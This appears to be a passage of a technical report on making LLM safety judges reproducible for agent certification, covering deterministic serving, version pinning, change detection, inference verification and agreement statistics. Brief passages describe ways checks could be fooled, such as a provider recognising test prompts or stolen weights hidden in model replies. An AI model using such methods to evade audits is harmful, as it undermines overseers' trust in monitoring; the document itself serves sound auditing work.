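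SGLang's deterministic mode also works at temperatures above 0. A user can attach a seed to each request, and because the scores no longer change from run to run, the same prompt and seed always give the same text. An auditor could run a judge with five published seeds, and anyone with the same configuration could reproduce all five verdicts.

vLLM, another widely used serving program, has a batch-invariant mode that users turn on with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation page for this mode, still describes it as a beta feature and warns that it may reduce speed. The page lists the models that the developers have checked, which include versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's open-weight models.

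The slowdown can be much larger than SGLang's 34%. Zhao and colleagues timed one generation step for a batch of 32 requests at 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. SGLang's developers measured a model with 8 billion parameters, while Zhao and colleagues worked with far larger models, so an auditor can't assume either figure applies to a different judge.

### Checking afterwards or keeping the batch one size

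Batch-invariant kernels also slow down requests that don't need them. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic output, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415. Their system, LLM-42, reached 911 in the same test by checking tokens after generating them:

1. The server generates a stretch of tokens, such as 64, in the usual fast way.
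2. It runs those tokens through the model again in a batch of fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same.
3. If all the tokens match, it keeps them. Otherwise it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check and continues from there.

The check takes fairly little time because a model can process many known tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new ones one by one. The server also replaces its stored intermediate results with those from the check, because small differences could otherwise carry over into later tokens.

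How much LLM-42 slows serving depends on how many requests need the check, and a certifier probably needs it for all of them. Gond and colleagues report that even when every request was checked, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one of their workloads. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that it was slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. In their tests, LLM-42 discarded about 18% of its fast tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model, and 45% on a model that sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The two teams used different models and serving programs, and each tested its own system, so a certifier should measure the slowdown on its chosen judge.

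Most ordinary kernels treat every position in a batch alike and change their order of addition only when the batch size changes. CoRun, which Zhao and colleagues built, therefore keeps the batch size fixed. It processes each prompt by itself, then generates text in a batch with a constant number of places (256 in the tests), filling any empty ones with dummy tokens. This let it keep most of the fast kernels, and it processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

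The method suits a certifier who submits 1,000 stored trajectories together, because most of the places will be in use. It is a poor choice for a runtime monitor that receives one request every few seconds, because nearly all the computation would go to processing dummy tokens.

Zhao and colleagues support their claim of determinism with a mathematical argument and a test. They ran 32 prompts on each of three models and generated at most 8 tokens per prompt. These outputs are short, given that the Feynman texts first differed at token 103. But they also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which can reveal a difference long before the text changes.

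### Deterministic modes that failed

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes more strictly. They counted two runs as matching only if the model's complete list of scores for the next token was the same in every bit. They tried four kinds of change that a user would never see. The table gives their results for vLLM with one of its attention options and for their own system, Vosti.

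| What changed | vLLM's normal mode, Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM's batch-invariant mode, Llama 3.1 8B | vLLM's batch-invariant mode, Gemma 3 4B | Vosti, either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other requests in the batch | 177 of 296 | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 | 296 of 296 |
| How the server divided up the prompt | 49 of 90 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Whether the model generated the text or read it as a prompt | 53 of 384 | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 384 of 384 |
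| Whether the server reused a cached prefix | 3 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched every comparison on Llama but failed in every category on Gemma. A different attention option improved some of the Gemma results, but there were still mismatches in all four categories. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed in every category on Gemma. On Llama, it passed everything with one attention option and only 3 of 384 comparisons in one category with another.

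Qin and colleagues traced some of the Gemma failures to a limit on how far back in the text parts of the model can attend. One attention kernel uses a different method depending on whether the longest text in the batch is long enough for the limit to matter. A long request from another user can therefore change the arithmetic for a short one, even in a mode intended to prevent this.

vLLM's list of checked models includes a version of Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so these failures don't contradict what vLLM claims. Most of them wouldn't change a verdict either, since a difference in the last bit of a score rarely changes the top token. But an auditor who turned on the setting for an unlisted model and reported that its output was deterministic would have been wrong.

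Vosti fixes its kernels in advance, regardless of server load, and reuses a cached result only if all the preceding tokens are identical. Computer-checked proofs show that batching, scheduling and caching cannot change the scores, provided the compiler and GPU behave as assumed. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than the normal modes and SGLang's deterministic mode. So far it runs only on a single GPU, which rules out the largest judges.

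### Who can use these remedies

All these remedies require control of the server, so only whoever runs the model can use them. A certifier can download an open-weight judge, run it in a deterministic mode that has passed tests on that model, and reproduce its verdicts exactly. A customer of a hosted service can't choose the kernels, the cache settings or the other requests in the batch. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness audits of medical agents, points out that an auditor usually can't even see how a hosted service groups requests.

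LLM-42 lets a user ask for deterministic output on a single request, so a provider could offer auditors this option without slowing down its whole service. Until it does, the customer can only rerun the judge and measure how often the verdicts change.

Even a certifier with full control gets a guarantee for only one serving configuration. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version, numerical format or the number of GPUs that share the model, and Vosti's has similar limits. In measurement science terms, deterministic serving gives perfect repeatability but does not ensure reproducibility in another laboratory.

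Determinism doesn't make the verdicts correct either. In the invented example, a deterministic server with greedy decoding would give each of the 20 close-call trajectories one fixed verdict. Suppose the certifier's server flags 9 of them. With the 10 that the judge always flags, the total is 19 and the agent passes. Another laboratory with different GPUs might flag 12, for a total of 22, and the agent would fail. Either laboratory would have to vary something on purpose, such as the seed at a temperature above 0, to find out that its result depended on 20 close calls.

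## Model updates and what version pinning fixes

A certifier who reruns a hosted judge after six months may get a different count because the provider has changed the service, even if the model's name is the same. Pinning means keeping the judge on one model version and one set of settings. It prevents some of these changes, but others happen in parts of the service that customers can't pin.

### What can change behind a model name

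A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A provider can change them by training the model further, perhaps to block a new way of getting round its safeguards, or by storing them in fewer bits to save money (quantization). Either step changes the model's token scores. New GPUs or serving software can also change the scores slightly by rounding differently.

Providers can also change the text around a request, including the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on X ran with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

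Many services also run safety filters that can cut an answer short. Judges are especially likely to trigger them, because records of unsafe behaviour contain the kind of text that the filters are designed to block. If a provider tightens its filter, some trajectories that used to be judged "unsafe" may get no verdict, and a program that counts only flags would then make the agent appear safer. A judging program can check for this on OpenAI's service, which returns a reason whenever the model stops writing and includes a content filter among the possible reasons.

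The same open-weight model can behave differently depending on which company serves it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which some companies' versions of Kimi K2 matched a reference version by only 61% to 72% on measures of how the model called tools. A certificate that names the judge only as "Kimi K2" therefore doesn't identify which company's version was used.

### Aliases and snapshots

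A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version. An auditor can't always tell from a name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, but claude-sonnet-4-6, which also has no date, is itself a snapshot. Anthropic dropped the dates from its names with the 4.6 generation and says the resulting confusion is common.

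OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra lists only one name, gpt-6-astra, so customers have no dated version to choose. OpenAI's name chat-latest, by contrast, is meant to point to different models over time. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI updated chat-latest on November 24, 2026, promises more updates, and recommends other models for production use. Google emails customers two weeks before it points a "latest" name, such as gemini-flash-latest, to a different model. A certifier who used such a name and missed the email could judge the first 500 trajectories with one model and the rest with another.

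### What providers promise about a snapshot

Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but says it may change the systems around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It says these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour and are the most likely cause of any unexpected difference a customer notices.

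Not all such differences are minor. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that kept Anthropic's service from sampling the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A fault like this could reverse the verdict of a judge that answers with a single token, even on a clear case, and pinning the model would not prevent this.

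OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent. In 2023 it made a stronger commitment, quoted in a post in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, not to make any changes that would affect a pinned model's outputs. Google's wording is even looser than OpenAI's current wording, saying that its stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI's *API Overview* advises customers to use pinned versions and keep running their own tests, which is sensible advice for certifiers too.

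### When the judge is retired

Providers withdraw old snapshots to free capacity for new ones. According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, after which requests to it fail. Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026, that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on November 30, 14 months after the date in the snapshot's name. It has said it will keep Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, for at least a year.

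OpenAI's minimum notice for shutting down a model is six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. However, it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, announcing on October 14, 2026, that it would shut the model down on January 14, 2027.

These dates already affect research on judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the judge in *The Instability of Safety*, is no longer available, and neither is Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges in *AgentJudgeBench*. Researchers can repeat *Risky-Bench* with its original judge, GPT-4.1, only until mid-January.

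Nobody can repeat the judging behind a certificate once the judge model is retired, although the retirement doesn't make the certificate false. If a customer disputes the certificate in the invented example after that, the certifier can produce the flags from its single run but can't show how easily the count could have exceeded the pass mark. The certifier could have shown this by running the judge several times and saving all the verdicts while the model was still available.

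Some judges can still be used after their retirement date. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model it has shut down, and Amazon and Google set their own schedules for some of the Claude models they host, although moving to another platform may change the serving configuration. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make the models available again, but has set no date. The safest choice is an open-weight judge, because the certifier can keep its own copy of the weights.

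### What a complete pin records

A complete record covers the request, the response and the rule that turns an answer into a verdict, as well as the model.

| Part of the judge | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact snapshot, provider and platform; for a downloaded model, a hash of the weight files (a short code that changes if the files do) |
| Request | Full policy and prompt, answer format, version of the provider's interface, and every setting, including defaults |
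| Response | Date, request identifier, model name returned, processing tier used, and the reason the model stopped writing |
| Serving configuration, where known | Type and number of GPUs, numerical format, serving software and its version, batching and cache settings |
| Verdict rule | The program that reads the answer, the number of retries, and the treatment of unusable answers |

The certifier needs to record default settings because the provider chooses them. OpenAI's defaults include a temperature of 1 and, for reasoning models, medium reasoning effort. The processing tier defaults to "auto", so the certifier has to check the response to see which tier the service used.

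Pinning the interface version can matter as much as pinning the model. In the interface version dated October 21, 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting for every model. A certifier who runs the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a temperature of 0 must pin an earlier interface version, or the requests will fail.

A certifier should also keep its own copy of the prompt. OpenAI used to let customers store reusable prompts on its servers, but it scheduled that feature to shut down on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move their prompts into their own code.

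The serving configuration is the hardest part to record for a hosted judge. OpenAI's responses have included a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration that handled the request, which customers could compare between runs. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint as deprecated, and if it is removed, customers will have to infer unannounced updates from changes in the judge's behavior.

### Log-probability tracking

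Chauvin and colleagues published a cheap way to do this in December 2025. With each token, some services return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely candidates. These log-probabilities vary between requests because of rounding, so a single difference doesn't prove that the model changed. But their average is stable, and a change to the model usually moves it.

The test works as follows:

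1. Send the model a very short prompt, such as the letter "x", and ask for one token of output with its log-probabilities. Repeat this, for example, 10 times.
2. Do the same in a later period.
3. For each candidate token, calculate its average log-probability in each period. If a token is missing from a response's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the token's true value can't be higher.
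4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result *S*.
5. Put all 20 responses in one pile, split them at random into two groups of 10, and calculate *S* again. Repeat this many times.
6. Find the share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one. If the share is very small, conclude that the service has changed.

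Steps 5 and 6 are called a permutation test. If nothing has changed, shuffling the dates on the responses should make no difference. Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in May, and −0.62, −1.00 and −3.10 in June. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.20 and 0.10, so their average, *S*, is 0.14. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.14, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

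Further training or quantization usually alters weights throughout a model, so almost any prompt shows some effect. Even the single letter "x" can reveal a change in how the model judges refund agents. In the researchers' tests, longer prompts worked only slightly better.

To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them a little further, removing some weights or adding random noise. They compared their method with model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues published in 2025, and with a plain test of 100 algebra questions. The accuracy figure below is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

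| Method | What the service must return | Accuracy | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in cost is more convincing than the lead in accuracy, because the uncertainty ranges for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap. The advantage is clearest for very small changes, such as a single step of further training, which log-probability tracking could often detect. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a lighter form of training that changes the weights much less.

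### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints across 10 providers, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. They sent each endpoint a request every hour for more than four months and compared each day's responses with the previous day's. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models. Fireworks had 9 changes across its 14 endpoints. OpenAI had none across its 19, although at the average rate it would have had about six over the time observed.

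That average was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a judge would have about a 58% chance of at least one during a one-year certificate. The rate varied too much between providers to apply this figure to a particular judge, but it suggests that certifiers need to check for changes during a certificate's term.

Open-weight models changed most, even though their weights are public. The company that hosts a model still chooses the numerical format, the software and the GPUs, so a certifier gets the stability of an open-weight judge only by running it or by controlling how someone else runs it.

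The study had no ground truth, so any of the 37 could be a false alarm. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. On one Chutes endpoint, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts tokens into text.

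The study could also have missed many changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and far outside the endpoint's usual range. A value of 1.0 means token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. Much smaller shifts can decide a close verdict, so the lack of detected changes on OpenAI's endpoints rules out large changes there but not small ones.

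### When a service hides its log-probabilities

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message stating that OpenAI does not support log-probabilities with reasoning models, although the same user got some from GPT-5.1. The method therefore can't be used on many of the models that a certifier would want as a judge.

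Model equality testing needs only the text of a model's responses. The auditor collects many responses to the same prompts in two periods and counts the positions where each pair of responses differs. If responses from different periods differ more than responses from the same period, the service has probably changed. Chauvin and colleagues used 25 prompts with 50-token answers, which explains the cost. The accuracy of 0.670 comes from only 10 responses per prompt. Collecting more would cost more but presumably raise the accuracy.

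*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper approach that also needs only text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. At a temperature near 0, the service returns the same token every time for an ordinary prompt, even after a small change to the model. For a border input, it returns sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can make one of them clearly more likely.

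Their method, B3IT, first sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature available and keeps those that get more than one answer. On most of the services tested, fewer than 1,500 requests were enough. The auditor then records how often each answer appears and later checks whether the proportions have changed. B3IT was about as accurate as the best methods that use log-probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest text-only method. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints.

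B3IT detects model changes using the same kind of near-ties that make some verdicts unstable, so a certifier could try using close-call trajectories to detect changes in a judge. If the judge used to flag one of these trajectories in half of its runs and now flags it in all of them, it has probably changed. However, several newer models don't allow a low temperature setting, and border inputs are much less sensitive to model changes at a temperature of 1.

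Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. According to the same paper, Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. At that rate, only about four of a day's 24 hourly test requests would be affected, and their effect on the average might be too small to notice. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and return stored answers, though it would risk its reputation.

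### Proving which model answered

Change detection compares a service's behavior with its own past behavior, so it can't show that the service ever ran the model it advertised. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) defines inference verification as confirming that a specific model, running correctly, produced a given text.

The strongest evidence would be a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the provider did the computation correctly, which an auditor can check without repeating the computation. These proofs currently take too long to produce to be practical. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, a proof for a 500-token verdict on one trajectory would take about 15 days.

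Their own method, Token-DiFR, has the auditor repeat the computation on a trusted copy of the model. The provider and the auditor share a seed, which determines a random number *gᵢ* for each possible token *i*. The model adds *T* × *gᵢ* to each token's score, where *T* is the temperature, and picks the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as the softmax formula. The auditor runs the prompt and the provider's answer through the trusted copy, adds the same random numbers, and checks whether the provider's token has the highest total at each position. Checking is several times faster than generating the answer because, as in LLM-42's check, the tokens are already known.

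Because of rounding differences, a single mismatched token doesn't prove a fault. In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched, but even at 98%, a 500-token verdict from an honest provider would contain about 10 mismatches. The auditor therefore measures the gap between the total for its own top token and the total for the provider's token. Rounding produces small gaps, while a different model or setting tends to produce more gaps or larger ones. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold taken from runs on trusted hardware.

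The method detected four-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. It was weaker when the auditor had to accept results from two types of GPU, because honest runs then differed more. For one 30-billion-parameter model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 became hard to detect. Numerical noise also leaves a dishonest provider some room to choose between nearly tied tokens. Rinberg and colleagues worried that stolen weights could be hidden in a model's replies. They calculated that their version of the check would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic from the 30-billion-parameter model.

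A provider could also send a compressed record of the model's internal numbers with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues used such records to detect four-bit compression of a model from just two tokens. But the record shows only that the model processed the text, so a provider could write any text it liked, run it through the right model afterwards, and produce a matching record.

Trusted hardware avoids the noise problem. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and use a key built into the chip to sign a statement of which software and weight files they loaded. The signature covers the files, not the token scores, so rounding doesn't affect it. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and needs the hash of the correct files to compare against.

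Auditors can already apply Token-DiFR to hosted open-weight models without the provider's help. They send requests at a temperature of 0, which needs no seed, and replay the answers on their own copy of the model. With a closed model, only someone who holds the weights can replay the answers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a separate verification server on isolated hardware, which could check answers without slowing the main service. A provider could let an independent assessor run this server.

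### Changing to a new judge

When a provider announces a retirement, the certifier has a limited time in which both judges are available. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare the results before switching. For a safety judge, the comparison needs a reference set, which is a collection of trajectories with trusted labels:

1. Run both judges several times on every trajectory, with the same policy and prompt. The repeats show how often each judge disagrees with itself, so that the certifier doesn't mistake random changes for a difference between the models.
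2. Compare the verdicts one trajectory at a time, not just the totals.
3. Calculate the new judge's sensitivity (the share of unsafe trajectories it flags) and specificity (the share of safe ones it passes) from the labels. The old judge's figures don't carry over.
4. Have people read the trajectories on which the judges disagree. If this leads to a new prompt, measure the error rates again on labelled trajectories that nobody used to write it.

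Suppose the reference set has 50 unsafe and 150 safe trajectories, with these results:

| Judge | Unsafe trajectories flagged | Safe trajectories flagged | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 45 of 50 | 3 of 150 | 48 |
| New | 40 of 50 | 8 of 150 | 48 |

The totals match, but sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80% and specificity from 98% to about 95%. A certifier who looked only at the totals would conclude that the new judge was equivalent. Treating the old judge's verdicts as the right answers would also be a mistake, because a better judge would be marked wrong wherever it corrected the old one's errors.

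If the old judge is no longer available, the certifier can compare the new one only with the old one's saved verdicts, which is another reason to run the reference set regularly and keep the results. When change detection detects a shift in the log-probabilities, these runs also show whether the verdicts have changed. Sixty days is probably enough for a changeover if the labels already exist, but not if people first have to read and label hundreds of trajectories.

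## Measuring how stable a judge is

To measure a judge's stability, a certifier runs the judge several times on the same trajectories and saves every verdict in a grid, with one row per trajectory and one column per run. The certifier can summarise the grid in a single number in several ways, which can give very different impressions. In the invented example, one such number is 99% and another is 0.74.

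### Counting pairs of runs

Suppose a judge reads one trajectory 10 times and returns "unsafe" 7 times and "safe" 3 times. Ten runs form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. A pair disagrees if one run returned "unsafe" and the other "safe", so 7 × 3 = 21 pairs disagree. The flip rate for this trajectory is 21/45, or about 47%.

More generally, if *a* of the 10 runs return "unsafe", the flip rate is *a*(10 − *a*)/45. This gives 20% when one run differs from the other nine and 56% for an even split. Putting the observed share of 0.7 into the earlier formula 2*p*(1 − *p*) would give only 42%, because that calculation also pairs each run with itself, and those pairs always match.

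A judge's flip rate is the average of its flip rates on each trajectory, and raw agreement is one minus this average. In the invented example, the expected flip rate is 1%, which matches the 99% agreement found earlier.

An average of 1% could also come from a judge that flags each of the 1,000 trajectories with a probability of about 0.5%. A certifier can give the first judge's 20 unstable trajectories to human readers, but the second judge has no such group, because it might flag any trajectory on the next run.

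Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, separates these cases by splitting the flip rate into two factors. The first is the waver share, which is the share of items whose verdict changes at least once during the reruns. The second is the flip rate among those items. Multiplying the two gives the overall flip rate.

Both parts depend on the number of runs. The table shows their expected values for the invented example.

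| Runs per trajectory | Overall flip rate | Waver share | Flip rate among wavering items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 1% | 1.5% | 67% |
| 5 | 1% | 1.9% | 53% |
| 10 | 1% | 2.0% | 50% |

More runs catch more of the close-call items, so the waver share rises towards 2% even though the judge hasn't changed. A waver share from three runs therefore can't be compared with one from ten.

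Some researchers instead report how often all the runs agree. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise risks and act on them, had three judges each assess the safety of 84 agent records three times. A Claude Opus judge gave the same verdict in all three runs on 98.8% of the records, a Gemini judge on 97.6%, and GPT-5.4 on 94.0%. Their verdicts varied between runs on 1, 2 and 5 records respectively.

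If the verdict can only be safe or unsafe, a split among three runs is always two against one, so two of the three pairs disagree. GPT-5.4's 94% therefore corresponds to a flip rate of 4% and a pairwise agreement of 96%. An auditor who compared the 94% with another judge's pairwise agreement of 96% would wrongly conclude that the two judges differ in stability.

### Why rare alarms flatter a judge

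In the invented example, the judge flags an average of 20 of the 1,000 trajectories per run. Suppose a useless judge ignored the trajectories and flagged each one at random with a probability of 2%. Two of its runs would both label 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.04% of trajectories "safe" and 0.04% "unsafe", so they would agree on about 96% by chance, which makes 99% agreement less impressive.

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give a similar example. If one label applies to 95% of items, two raters who label at random in those proportions will agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

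A certifier learns more from comparing the alarms themselves. On average, 5 of the 20 alarms in one run disappear in the next, and about 5 new ones replace them, all involving close-call items. Raw agreement is 99% and the expected total is still 20, even though a quarter of the alarms have changed.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the standard formula:

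κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the invented example, kappa is (0.99 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.74. When alarms are rare, kappa is close to the share of alarms that recur on the next run, which here is 0.75.

The correction can be large for real judges. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human labels on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. For every judge, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. The best judge matched the human labels on 85% of comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.51.

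Kappa depends on the mix of trajectories as well as on the judge. If a developer adds 9,000 trajectories that the judge never flags, raw agreement rises to 99.9% but kappa stays at about 0.75, which is an advantage of kappa. However, if the judge always flags 200 of the original 1,000 trajectories rather than 10, kappa rises to 0.97. The judge is still inconsistent on the same 20 trajectories, but they now make up a small share of its alarms.

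Some researchers think kappa understates stability when one verdict is rare. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, reports a yes-or-no check on which judges agreed with themselves 99.8% of the time but had an average kappa of 0.523. Shergadwala calls such low values statistical artifacts and prefers Gwet's AC1, which was 0.996. AC1 assumes much less chance agreement than kappa does when one verdict is rare.

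AC1 is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know how often a verdict changes. But a certifier counts alarms, and AC1 is 0.99 in the invented example even though a quarter of the alarms disappear on a rerun. If a single judge had a kappa of about 0.5 with alarms this rare, roughly half its alarms would disappear on a rerun, which matters for a certificate with a pass mark of 20.

### McDonald's omega

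Reliability coefficients come from psychological testing, where researchers want to know how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. For a judge, the trajectories take the place of the people. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, proposed one called McDonald's omega:

ω = (Σλ*ᵢ*)² / [(Σλ*ᵢ*)² + Σθ*ᵢᵢ* + 2Σθ*ᵢⱼ*]

The formula treats each run as a noisy measurement of one underlying judgment. λ*ᵢ* is how closely run *i* follows that judgment, θ*ᵢᵢ* is the variance of the run's random error, and θ*ᵢⱼ* is the covariance between the errors of runs *i* and *j*, which the formula sums over all pairs. If the errors are independent and all *n* runs are alike, the formula simplifies to ω = *n*λ² / (*n*λ² + θ).

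In the invented example, "safe" counts as 0 and "unsafe" as 1. The variance of the verdict probabilities across trajectories, λ², is 0.0146. The average variance between runs on the same trajectory, θ, is 0.005. For a single run, the coefficient is 0.0146 / 0.0196, or 0.74, the same as kappa. For five runs it is 0.94, and for ten it is 0.97.

Omega rises with the number of runs because it describes their combined result. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty cite a common rule of thumb that anything above 0.9 is "excellent". A developer could truthfully report an excellent omega of 0.97 from ten reruns and then base the certificate on one run, which has a reliability of only 0.74.

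Schroeder and Wood-Doughty had three small open-weight judges choose the best of five answers, 100 times per question, varying only the random draws. Omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at temperatures from 0.25 to 1, and was exactly 1 at a temperature of 0. They don't find the latter reassuring, because repeating one draw 100 times gives no more evidence than a single draw. On a simpler task, in which the judge marked an answer right or wrong against a reference answer, omega was 0.99.

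Like kappa, reliability coefficients depend on the material being judged. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu calculated KR-20, a related coefficient that measures consistency across checklist points instead of across runs. KR-20 was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked equally unreliable. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality.

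Zhu recommends reporting every such coefficient next to its value on trusted labels. A certifier with a reference set can do this for KR-20. For omega from reruns, the value on trusted labels is always 1 because those labels never change between runs, so it is more useful to report how many trajectories the judge flags.

### Four judges, ten reruns

In September 2026, Ayyagari of Google published the most detailed measurements of flip rates. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all running on Google's cloud platform at temperature 0. They assessed answers from ten chatbots on three benchmarks, with ten reruns each. The answers stayed the same across reruns, so any change in a verdict came from the judge or the service running it.

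These verdicts concerned answer quality, not safety. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge decided whether a chatbot's answer was better than, worse than or tied with a fixed reference answer. On MT-Bench, it scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a flip means the lead between two chatbots changed. The MT-Bench column covers only the first turn of each conversation, because the judge saw second-turn answers without their context.

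| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed | 14.71% |

On the first two benchmarks, flip rates ranged from 0.13% to almost 10%. Nearly all of this difference comes from the waver share, which on Arena-Hard was 12.5% for Gemini and about 0.4% for Haiku. On the comparisons where a judge wavered, its flip rate was between 34% and 40% for every judge, including 39.6% for Gemini.

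Readers can learn little about the judges from this near-constant figure. If every split of ten votes from 1–9 to 9–1 is equally likely on wavering items, the average flip rate among those items is 40.7%. The same calculation gives 50% for five runs. Ayyagari therefore recommends publishing both parts but comparing judges by their waver share, at the same number of runs.

Although Gemini's verdicts changed often, its first-placed chatbot, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Two nearly tied Llama models swapped places lower down. The two Sonnet judges were less stable. From one Arena-Hard run to another, Sonnet 4.5's top three changed at least half the time, as did Sonnet 4.6's top five.

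As in the earlier tests of judges, most of the flips cancelled out in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), where GPT-4.1 compared two chatbots on about 500 prompts at temperature 0. Between two runs, 105 outcomes changed, 56 in favour of one chatbot and 49 in favour of the other. Across three runs, an average of 21.2% of outcomes changed between any two runs, but the overall score moved by only about one point on a 100-point scale.

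Yorke's rate is well above Ayyagari's. Yorke compared two chatbots of similar quality, which creates many close calls, and based each outcome on two judgments that showed the answers in opposite orders. The judge also wrote out its reasoning. When Yorke used shorter instructions and asked for only the label, only 2% to 7% of outcomes changed, depending on the version of the prompt. However, the experiment does not show that these steadier verdicts were more accurate.

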